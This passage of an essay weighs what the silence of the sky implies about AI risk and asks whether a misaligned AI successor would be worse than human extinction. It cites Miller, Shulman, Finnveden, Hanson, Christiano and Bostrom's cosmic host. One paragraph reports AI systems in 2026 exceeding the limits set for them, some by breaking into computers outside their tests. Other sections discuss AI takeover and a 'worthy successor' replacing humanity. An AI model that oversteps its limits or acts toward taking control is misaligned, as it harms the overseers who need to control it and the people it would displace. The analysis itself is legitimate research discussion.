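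SIA, the disputed rule that favours hypotheses with more observers like us, makes both kinds of expansion extremely unlikely in this case. The ratio is still 3 to 2, and the chance of an AI catastrophe that is not followed by visible expansion is still about 10 per cent. So even someone who fully accepts Grace's argument that "AI is no big threat" can apply it only to AIs that would expand visibly.

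The ratio would change if one kind of expansion were harder to see. People who valued wilderness might spread widely and leave most stars alone, in which case silence would count mainly against misaligned AI. A misaligned AI that spread at almost the speed of light would have the opposite effect, since few observers would see it before it arrived. We have no good way to judge which effect is larger.

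### When two dangers are better than one

*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* also makes the reverse inference, that someone confident that an expansive AI is the main danger ahead should conclude that most of the filter is behind us, because otherwise we would see the AIs of earlier species. The economist James Miller (2018) develops this tension in *When two existential risks are better than one*. He treats a late filter and a hostile AI as anti-correlated, meaning each is less likely if the other is real, and builds Bayesian models in which we face at most one of the two dangers but may receive evidence for both. He concludes that convincing evidence for both should possibly make us more optimistic about long-term survival than evidence for only one.

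This could happen, for example, if a hostile AI is the lesser danger. Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, explain that if every species faces a serious risk from hostile AI, the empty sky makes an early filter more likely. In the toy case, suppose we learned that the chance of misaligned expansion is 6 per cent. That value occurs only with the high value of $q$, so we would know that we had no predecessors, and the chance of endorsed expansion would rise from 1.3 to 4 per cent.

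But if we learned instead that the high $q$ was correct and consisted of 0.09 misaligned and 0.01 endorsed expansion, the chance of endorsed expansion would fall to 1 per cent. Evidence that AI is dangerous is therefore good news only if it is stronger evidence against a severe late filter than it is evidence that AI is hard to control.

Conflicting warnings may also cast doubt on the method that produced them. Suppose there is initially a 10 per cent chance that a late filter will destroy us, a 10 per cent chance that a hostile AI will, and an 80 per cent chance that neither will. The first two outcomes cannot both happen. The table compares two made-up accounts of how our warnings go wrong. In one, there is a 90 per cent chance that our method of assessing danger is perfect and a 10 per cent chance that it is worthless, in which case each warning is a coin toss. In the other, each warning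 is right nine times in ten, and the errors are independent.

| How warnings go wrong | Chance of doom after a warning about one danger only | Chance of doom after warnings about both |
|---|---|---|
| The whole method is perfect or worthless | 83% | 20% |
| Each warning errs independently | 53% | 69% |

In the upper row, a perfect method could never warn of both dangers, so two warnings prove that the method is worthless, and the estimate returns to the initial 20 per cent. In the lower row, a second warning raises the estimate further. A second warning can therefore lower the estimated risk if the same mistake could have produced both warnings, for instance if the people who assess risks tend to be pessimistic about everything.

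Häggström and Rhodes (2019), in *Guest editorial*, note that Miller's result depends on "the right kind of tension" between the dangers. That tension disappears if an AI disaster can leave no detectable civilization behind. A blogger who had attended a lecture by Miller objected in *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future* (2020) that an AI can be much cleverer than its makers without foreseeing all the effects of its actions, and might wreck the conditions it depends on, as living things have repeatedly done on Earth. An AI that destroyed itself this way would be part of a late filter, so evidence for a late filter could also be evidence for dangerous AI.

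### Would our precautions already have failed elsewhere?

A severe late filter would also be a problem for anyone trying to reduce the risk. Carl Shulman's *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012) introduces this problem with a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper used. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day, having known all along that they would meet there.

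Shulman compares this with a world in which nearly all civilisations like ours fail to colonise the stars. Such civilisations must almost never adopt a strategy that works. If we adopt a strategy, that suggests civilisations like ours tend to adopt it, and therefore that it usually fails. Suppose $K$ civilisations reached our stage, a share $a$ of them tried the strategy, and it led to visible expansion with probability $s$. The chance that the strategy produced no visible expansion anywhere is about

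$$e^{-K a s}$$

If half of a million predecessors tried a strategy, its chance of success, $s$, would have to be below about 1.4 in a million for silence to be at least 50 per cent likely. If the strategy had a 10 per cent chance of success, no more than about seven of the million could have tried it for silence to be that likely.

Shulman makes an exception for a strategy that looks very good on its merits and became possible only through a bizarre fluke, which might give us reason for hope. Knowing about the Great Filter does not qualify, since any species with telescopes could notice the same silence. Government action based on that knowledge might count for a little more if few other species' governments ever took it, but we cannot find out how unusual that is.

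This follows from a severe late filter, but it applies to fewer precautions than the word "fatalism" suggests. The silent sky is evidence about colonisation, and a precaution could have kept a million species alive and at home for a billion years each without leaving anything for us to see. The argument doesn't favour doing nothing either, because many of the failed civilisations presumably did nothing.

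The silence also gives us no reason for despair unless we are almost certain of a severe late filter. Suppose a precaution would add one percentage point to the chance of endorsed expansion if $q$ is high, and nothing if $q$ is low. In the toy case, its expected benefit is half a point before we consider the silence and a third of a point afterwards. If we give SIA a 10 per cent chance of being the right rule, the benefit is about 0.3 points. It becomes negligible, at about a millionth of a point, only if we are nearly certain that SIA is right.

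Turchin and Yampolskiy propose that a civilisation could try to escape the predicament by using a random number generator to decide which technologies to develop, in the hope of avoiding the one that destroys every other civilisation. If 100 predecessors had failed, they suggest about seven random yes-or-no decisions. That gives 128 combinations and, if only one of them is safe, a chance of survival below 1 per cent. They recognise that if every civilisation did this, the random choices themselves would destroy almost all of them, so they suggest first tossing a coin to decide whether to use the method.

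Making decisions at random might give us a small chance of surviving a late filter, but it would be disastrous if there were no such filter. Suppose careful planning gives us a 50 per cent chance of survival without a late filter and practically none with one, while random decisions give us one chance in 128 either way. Random decisions are then the better choice only if we are more than 98.4 per cent sure of a late filter. Turchin and Yampolskiy accept that randomising makes sense only for someone who is sure the other explanations of the silence are false. The silence, the fossil record and the models of risk don't justify that much confidence.

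### What policy could follow

Miller and Felton, whom Turchin and Yampolskiy quote at length, give milder advice. They argue that earlier civilisations are most likely to have tried the strategies that take few resources and look promising, so the silence is a reason to favour less obvious ones. They suggest that astronomers look for knowledge that was out of reach in the past. If a civilisation a billion years ago could not have detected dark energy, for example, we might put extra effort into using what we know about it. They also recommend searching for planets destroyed by physics experiments. This is more useful than choosing strategies for their novelty, because the search could reveal a specific danger, and a strategy that nobody has tried may simply be a bad one.

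They apply the same logic to AI, arguing that the silence should make us slightly more willing to try to build a self-improving superintelligence. A failed attempt might produce an AI that expands and destroys everything in its path. We see no such AIs, so other civilisations probably haven't tried this often, and it may be an escape route they missed. This inference holds only if failed attempts are visible. If most of them destroy the machines along with their makers, many civilisations could have tried without leaving a trace. And if no other civilisation ever reached our stage, none has tried any plan, so the silence is no reason to prefer superintelligence to the alternatives.

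Garrett thinks AI is the filter, and he calls for rapid regulation of AI and for settlements on other planets. Both may be good ideas, but his diagnosis is an odd argument for them. His figures imply that about 50 million civilisations have arisen in the Milky Way. If a tenth of them regulated AI, the galaxy would have at least a 50 per cent chance of looking empty only if each of those had no more than about a one in seven million chance of expanding. So either regulation almost never leads to expansion, or hardly any other species tried it. The case for regulation is stronger if Garrett has overestimated the number of civilisations, because then there is no long record of failure against it.

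In *Beware future filters*, Hanson lists dangers that could be late filters, excluding AI that would leave a visible mark. The remaining candidates are engineered pandemics, nuclear war, sudden extreme climate change, slowly spreading self-replicating nanomachines, hostile aliens and a totalitarian government that ends growth. He therefore concludes that we should stop broadcasting to aliens and build more and better refuges, where some people could survive a disaster. Refuges would protect against most of these dangers, but not against the totalitarian government.

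In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson is less sure what to recommend. He estimates that the Earth can support life for another 1.5 billion years, so even if a disaster killed most animals and plants, evolution would probably have time to produce another technological species. Such a disaster would be a delay rather than a filter. A government that forbade expansion into space could be harder to recover from. It might fear that colonists would escape its control and one day outgrow it, and might enforce the ban for as long as life lasted. Hanson doesn't think this is likely, but he doubts that it is much less likely than the death of all life on Earth. Since a world government could prevent wars but also impose such a ban, he does not know whether more or less world government would be better.

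The same difficulty applies to AI, because an authority able to stop anyone anywhere from building a dangerous system might also be able to stop anyone from leaving. But for the people alive at the time, a ban on leaving is a far smaller loss than extinction, so someone who cares mainly about survival can support strict international controls without settling Hanson's question.

*Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) presents the argument to the US intelligence community as a lesson about human-made risks. But the filter is a misleading way to rank dangers, because some of the worst threats to humanity may stop too few civilizations, or be too visible from afar, to explain why we see no aliens.

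### How direct evidence compares

In 2010 Hanson gave little weight to models of particular dangers because most of them were "mostly vague intuitions". He worried about existential risk mainly because of the filter and the anthropic arguments that enlarge it. But Verendel and Häggström found that what the silence implies for our future depends critically on the probabilities one starts with. Researchers also have more direct evidence than they did in 2010, because they can now study capable AI systems.

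Direct evidence about extinction is still hard to get. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that even indirect tests typically require someone to build a powerful AI, which would increase the risk the tests are meant to measure. The paper therefore turns to theoretical models and sets out five conditions that any model must meet before we can learn much from it about the risk from AIs that pursue goals of their own.

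We can divide the problem into parts that evidence could bear on. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming that powerful, people might ban the research, the systems' goals might keep them from destroying us, or we might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each of these had a 50 per cent chance of saving us when the others had failed, the risk of destruction would be about 6 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance for each, it would be about 66 per cent. Laboratory tests, engineering results and political events provide evidence about all four, but our failure to detect alien civilizations provides almost none about any of them separately.

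Expert surveys give a rough summary of how informed people weigh such evidence. In 2023, Katja Grace, who devised the SIA argument about the filter, led a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 10 per cent for a slightly reworded question that mentioned people's inability to control AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median among forecasters with the best records was 0.38 per cent. Miller (2023), in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, puts our chance of survival at only 10 to 40 per cent.

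These figures measure opinion, and both surveys came before today's systems. In the toy case, silence lowered the total AI risk by less than a percentage point, which is far smaller than the gaps between these figures. Disagreement about the direct evidence therefore matters much more than the silence does, except to people who are nearly certain about SIA.

During 2026, AI developers and outside evaluators documented systems that went beyond the limits people had set for them, in some cases by breaking into computers outside the tests they were supposed to be taking. These cases are evidence that developers don't fully control present systems. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the developers discovered them and could stop the systems, and because engineers may learn to fix the faults.

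Even modest evidence of this kind can change the ratio of misaligned to endorsed expansion, which silence does not affect. Suppose the ratio of 3 to 2 in the toy case reflects our uncertainty about whether powerful AI is hard to control, with every expansion misaligned if it is hard and endorsed if it is easy. An observation that is twice as likely if control is hard as if it is easy would change the ratio to 3 to 1. After accounting for silence, the probability of misaligned expansion would then be 2.5 per cent instead of 2.0, and that of endorsed expansion 0.8 per cent instead of 1.3. Researchers can repeat such tests on each new generation of systems. Five independent results of the same strength would multiply the odds by 32, but results from similar systems are not fully independent, so the true factor would be smaller.

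## Does it matter who inherits the reachable universe?

A misaligned successor that expands through space may destroy more value than extinction alone would, so it could deserve more attention than its probability suggests. The reachable universe is the region that probes from Earth could ever reach despite the expansion of space. If humanity died out and left no machines running, other civilisations could still settle that region, but an expanding successor would take much of it first.

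A short calculation shows when this difference matters. Take all the resources that a civilisation from Earth would reach before anyone else. Suppose they are worth $H$ per unit if people decide how to use them, $A$ if other civilisations do, and $M$ if a misaligned successor does. Let $s$ be the share that others would eventually take if nobody from Earth did. Compared with a future that people direct, the losses per unit are

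$$\text{extinction: } H - sA \qquad\qquad \text{misaligned succession: } H - M$$

Succession is the greater loss whenever $sA$ exceeds $M$. For example, if $H$ is 1, $A$ is 0.5, $s$ is 0.6 and $M$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 from extinction and 0.9 from succession. With the same $A$ and $M$, extinction would be the greater loss only if others took less than a fifth of the resources.

The formula assumes the successor spreads as far as people would have. A quiet successor would leave nearly everything to others, so in this respect it would be about as bad as extinction.

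### How much would others take?

In 2019, Lukas Finnveden estimated $s$ starting from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's distributions for how often life and intelligence arise, but with a lower typical value for how often life arises. He then took into account that nobody has reached our galaxy, so expanding civilisations cannot be very common. But he also applied SIA, which favours a universe with many civilisations like ours. Together, these considerations favour a universe about as crowded as it could be without anyone having reached us already. In such a universe, others will eventually take most of the space that is still empty.

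Finnveden prefers a different rule, which does not change the probabilities but counts a decision once for every copy of the person who makes it. If one possible universe contains a thousand times as many copies of us as another, our choice has a thousand times as many effects there, so we should give that universe more weight when deciding what to do. For someone who wants as much total value as possible, this rule and SIA lead to the same choices.

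He simulated the result with 100,000 points representing about 400 billion galaxies, and let civilisations spread at 80 per cent of the speed of light. On average, a civilisation from Earth was the first to reach only about 5 per cent of the reachable universe. Without it, others would eventually have taken 64 per cent of that territory and the remaining 36 per cent would have stayed empty, so $s$ is 0.64.

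The estimate changed little when he varied the physics. It fell to 51 per cent if probes could not speed up again on long journeys. It was 49 per cent if habitable planets formed early and produced civilisations quickly, and 81 per cent if both happened late. But all of these tests gave extra weight to universes with many copies of us.

In a 2025 series of essays, Maxime Riché showed that the estimate depends heavily on that weighting. He treats 64 per cent as a cautious figure and prefers 84 per cent, which he got by measuring areas on graphs from Cook's version of the grabby-aliens model. Without the extra weight, he puts the share at no more than about 1 per cent on Finnveden's starting assumptions and 50 per cent on Cook's. The choice of anthropic rule therefore matters far more than the speed of the probes.

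A severe late filter would also make $s$ small, because hardly any other species would expand. Finnveden sets aside universes where expansion is practically impossible, since nobody on Earth could affect distant resources there either.

Like Hanson, Riché notes that the Earth might later produce another technological species. If the chance of this were 25 per cent, and the new species took everything that others left, an $s$ of 0.6 would rise to 0.7. But stars would burn fuel before anyone arrived. If a fifth of the usable energy were gone by then, a share of 0.6 would be worth only 0.48.

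The next table keeps $H$ at 1 and varies the other assumptions.

| Assumptions | $A$ | $s$ | $M$ | Loss from extinction | Loss from misaligned succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Nobody else comes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Finnveden's share, others as good as us | 1 | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Riché's share, others as good as us | 1 | 0.84 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
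| Others do harm | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| The successor is as good as others | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| The successor does harm | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.70 | 1.50 |

### Would others use it well?

Riché also hypothesises that a spacefaring civilisation from Earth would create about as much value as others would with the same resources. He starts from the mediocrity (or Copernican) principle that we are probably typical, and says the hypothesis still needs research. If it is true and $s$ is high, he thinks people who care about the distant future should put less effort into preventing extinction and more into trying to make sure that any civilisation that does expand from Earth has good values.

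The strength of this conclusion depends mainly on $A$. Preventing misaligned succession is worth 5.6 times as much as preventing an equally likely extinction if we use the fourth row, but only 1.3 times as much if we use the first.

Being typical doesn't determine what $A$ should be, because we could be an average civilisation and still reasonably prefer our own. Finnveden points out that if there are no moral facts, and value depends on what each of us cares about, you have more reason to expect other humans to share your values than to expect aliens to. Someone who expects other civilisations to do more harm than good would also have an extra reason to prevent human extinction, because our descendants would occupy some of the territory those civilisations would otherwise take.

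Many of the others may themselves be misaligned machines. Suppose that in a share $e$ of the other expansions, the founders or successors they approve of are in charge and create value $B$, while misaligned machines run the rest and create $M$. Then

$$A = eB + (1-e)M$$

If $B$ is 0.8, $M$ is 0.1 and $e$ is 40 per cent, $A$ is 0.38. With an $s$ of 0.6, others would create 0.23 if we went extinct, more than the 0.1 our own misaligned successor would create. If $e$ is only 5 per cent, others would create 0.08, and extinction would be a greater loss than misaligned succession. So the more common misaligned succession is elsewhere, the less value others would create in our absence.

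Finnveden's model also assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. Neighbours might instead fight over territory, which could destroy much of its value, or trade and make it worth more. A misaligned successor that refused to bargain could therefore reduce the value of space it never occupied.

### Would a machine successor have value?

Some writers would object to the low value of $M$. Moravec thought people should give their machine offspring every advantage, then bow out once they could no longer contribute. In his interview with Patel, Sutton described the arrival of designed minds as one of the great transitions in the history of the universe. He said people could choose to see the machines as offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified.

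Hanson argues that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. Biological descendants would also eventually have values we would find strange and take control of the world from earlier generations. He sees no good reason to be much more hostile to descendants made of silicon.

He is right that keeping the future biological wouldn't preserve our present values. But values change between human generations as parents raise their children and live alongside them for decades, and nothing guarantees a similar process with machines. If AI systems changed much faster than people, they could move further from human values in a few years than our grandchildren would in a lifetime.

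The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the comparison with children in a 2018 essay. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes his remark that many people have a strong intuition that we should be happy for our AI descendants. Christiano replied that comparing AIs to corporations would be just as accurate. An automated company that spread through the galaxy in pursuit of something like profit would also be our creation, but it is far from obvious that we should be glad if it succeeded. He didn't think either comparison was close enough to settle the question.

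*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* makes the opposite complaint, that critics rely on a stereotype. They tend to picture a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, or assume that an unaligned AI would have random preferences. The evidence that this picture shapes people's judgements is thin, since it comes partly from a Twitter poll. But the complaint has some merit, because developers train current systems on an enormous amount of human writing, which could give them aims that overlap with ours. They could also understand human values very well without caring about them.

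If only conscious beings can have lives that go well or badly, a successor civilisation with no conscious minds would have an $M$ of zero, whatever it achieved. A conscious successor could be worse. It might build large numbers of worker minds that feel pain, because pain controls behaviour efficiently, and it might have no reason to care how much they suffered.

$M$ also depends on whether each part of a good future has value on its own or only when the others are present. Suppose a good successor would have five traits, such as consciousness, concern for others and curiosity, and that a particular AI has an independent 80 per cent chance of having each. If each trait contributes a fifth of the value, the expected value is 0.8 of the maximum. If the future is worthless unless all five are present, it is 0.33. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for something close to the second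 view, that losing even one essential part of human values could make the future almost worthless.

### Choosing a successor

Dan Faggella, the founder of an AI market-research company, accepts that most possible successors would be bad and asks which ones should steer the future, a question he also puts to researchers in his interview series, The Trajectory. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* describes his idea of a "worthy successor". Faggella means an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future of life. His two main conditions are that it be conscious and that it keep developing new abilities and new kinds of experience.

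These conditions would rule out an unconscious factory, but they don't require the successor to be kind to anyone else. They would also be hard to check. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in machines, and a system that learned from human writing could describe rich experiences whether or not it had any. A mistaken handover might be impossible to reverse.

Christiano had a more practical use for the question. If people found a kind of AI that would be a good successor and was easier to build than an aligned one, they could build it as a fallback. Suppose people have a probability $p$ of keeping control if they go ahead with ordinary AI, and otherwise lose control to a misaligned successor. If we consider only the use of distant resources, handing over to a successor worth $G$ is better when

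$$G > pH + (1-p)M$$

If $H$ is 1, $M$ is 0.1 and the chance of keeping control is 50 per cent, $G$ would have to exceed 0.55. If the chance of keeping control is 90 per cent, $G$ would have to exceed 0.91. The fallback therefore appeals mainly to people who expect alignment to fail.

Christiano gave an example that he admitted was implausible. We would simulate the Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and give them control of it. They would run on computers, perhaps thinking a thousand times faster than we do. Any AI they built later would have a smaller speed advantage over them than over us, so they might find it easier to control.

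Christiano's case for such generosity rests partly on the golden rule. If many civilisations in a large universe face the same choice, each might do better under a policy of handing over to worthy strangers than under a policy of never handing over. This works only if the strangers would follow the same policy, so he suggested giving a simulated civilisation control with a probability equal to the chance that it would do the same for another.

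Readers of his essay pointed out that this would be hard to judge. The simulated people might realise that someone was watching and pretend to be generous. To see what they would really do, we might have to simulate them simulating somebody else, and doing that in full would take more computing power than the simulation they run.

*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* returns to Christiano's question and considers whether an unaligned AI might be valuable by its own values as well as by ours. The distinction matters because nearly any agent with goals would approve of a future that achieves them. A paperclip maximiser would consider a universe full of paperclips a success, but its approval gives us no reason to agree.

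### What living people could object to

Samuel's *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'* contrasts people who favour succession with humanists who want AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Humanists can reject succession even if the successor would be happier or wiser than we are, because someone who might make better use of what you have still has no right to take it.

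The simplest objection to letting machines replace humanity is that people haven't consented to it. A handful of companies and governments could decide for eight billion people, most of whom have never heard of the debate. Supporters could answer that future generations never consent to the world they inherit, but the people whom machines would displace are alive now and can be asked.

Existing people also have claims that don't depend on the value of distant galaxies. Let $C$ be the loss if everyone alive dies, on the same scale as $H$. Extinction and a takeover that kills everyone both include this loss, so the comparison between them stays the same. If the successor takes control but leaves people alive and well, the loss is $H - sA + C$ for extinction and still $H - M$ for succession. With the original figures, extinction is then worse if $C$ is greater than 0.2.

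Someone who judges outcomes only by total welfare will probably make $C$ tiny, because distant galaxies could support far more lives than the Earth. But anyone who thinks that killing people wrongs them in a way no number of future lives can outweigh will put $C$ far above 0.2, or refuse to place it on the scale. For that person, a peaceful loss of control is clearly better than extinction, and who gets the galaxies hardly matters.

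Work on alignment is valuable on all of these views, though for different reasons. If $M$ were nearly as high as $H$, aligning an AI would add little to the value of the distant future, but it could still save everyone alive. So a high $M$ is a poor reason to be relaxed about losing control.

### The cosmic host

So far, we have judged each possible heir by human standards. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that the preferences of more powerful beings elsewhere may matter too. The "cosmic host" is his term for whoever's preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It could be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the people running a simulation we live in, or gods.

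Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists. If we live in a simulation, somebody runs it, and if the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Either could be true even if no other civilisation is within range of our telescopes, so our failure to detect one is only weak evidence against a host.

He then argues roughly as follows:

1. Members of the host may care what happens in places they don't control.
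2. They can influence those places indirectly. They may predict how a distant civilisation will behave and let their own actions depend on the prediction, which gives that civilisation a reason to behave as they would like.
3. They may share norms, because they deal with one another, predict one another's choices, or develop similar values as they advance.
4. We would have both selfish and moral reasons to respect those norms.
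5. We should therefore design any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen" that respects them too.

The selfish reason is that the host's members may be able to help or harm us or things we care about. Bostrom illustrates the moral reason with a shared sleeping compartment on a train. If all the other passengers want the window open, you may have a duty to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. He adds that if there are moral truths, beings who know far more than we do about everything else probably know more about those too.

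A good cosmic citizen would cooperate with others and limit its demands. Bostrom suggests that it might be easier to give an AI goals that modest resources can satisfy than to align it fully with what people want. The earlier figures show why that could matter. Suppose a misaligned successor used a tenth of the resources it could reach and left the rest alone. The value of the whole would be

$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.28$$

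The loss would then be 0.72 instead of 0.9, almost the same as for extinction, and people might survive on what it left. Even someone who doubts that there is a cosmic host therefore has good reason to want modest goals.

Bostrom thinks human values are modest in this sense, since most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. If alignment failures tend to produce AIs with greedy and conflicting goals, the host would probably prefer us to solve alignment. But if such failures nearly always produced AIs with the same goal, and such AIs made up most of the host, it might prefer us to fail.

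*What can we say about the cosmic host* examines the argument's assumptions. The argument holds only if advanced civilisations are rational in a way we would recognise, can coordinate, and care about what happens on a very large scale. Their preferences must also give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. Many civilisations might not meet these conditions. Some might be indifferent to distant places, hide from their neighbours, or stay inactive until the universe cools. If most of the powerful civilisations had no part in the host's agreements, those agreements would have less moral authority.

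Distance also makes ordinary bargaining almost impossible, because messages between galaxies take millions of years. Civilisations could instead try to predict one another, but that works best between similar minds. *What can we say about the cosmic host* points to dolphins and octopuses, which are intelligent and well adapted to their surroundings but show no sign of developing our kind of technology. It also distinguishes a norm, which parties of equal power uphold because each expects the others to, from a rule that a stronger party can impose with almost no effort. An imposed rule might give us a prudential reason to obey, but not much of a moral one.

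Even if norms exist, we don't know what they are. *What can we say about the cosmic host* proposes five that many reflective and cooperative civilisations might share:

- keep an accurate picture of the world
- give some moral weight to every being that can be wronged
- put the prevention of extreme suffering first
- cooperate with others where choices are linked
- avoid irreversible steps

These are sensible, but human ethics already supports all of them, so the host adds little to what we should do. They also leave out friendship, play, beauty and much else that people value. *What can we say about the cosmic host* asks whether a future without such things would be worse or only less human, and notes that we might fail to recognise rich values very different from our own.

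*What can we say about the cosmic host* reports early tests in which different families of language models settled into different attitudes, and written principles did not easily shift the models' focus on human concerns. The tests show how hard it would be to study any of this directly, because the results are evidence about how developers train current systems but little evidence about whether a superintelligence would agree with alien superintelligences.

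The host affects Bostrom's practical advice most on the question of timing. He thinks the host would want us to build a superintelligence eventually, because a superintelligence could work out the norms and act on them, so he expects the host to dislike delays that might become permanent. He contrasts a worldwide six-month ban with a voluntary six-month pause by a leading developer to check its safety measures. The developer's pause would eventually end because rivals would catch up, but the ban might gain support and become permanent.

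We could also reach the opposite conclusion from the same premises. A host that cared about distant regions would strongly want to keep a greedy AI out of them, and might gladly wait centuries for us to get the design right. Bostrom allows for this when he says the host may want us to solve alignment first if the wait does not make permanent failure much more likely. Without knowing what the host values, we can't tell how much risk of permanent failure it would accept in exchange for a safer design.
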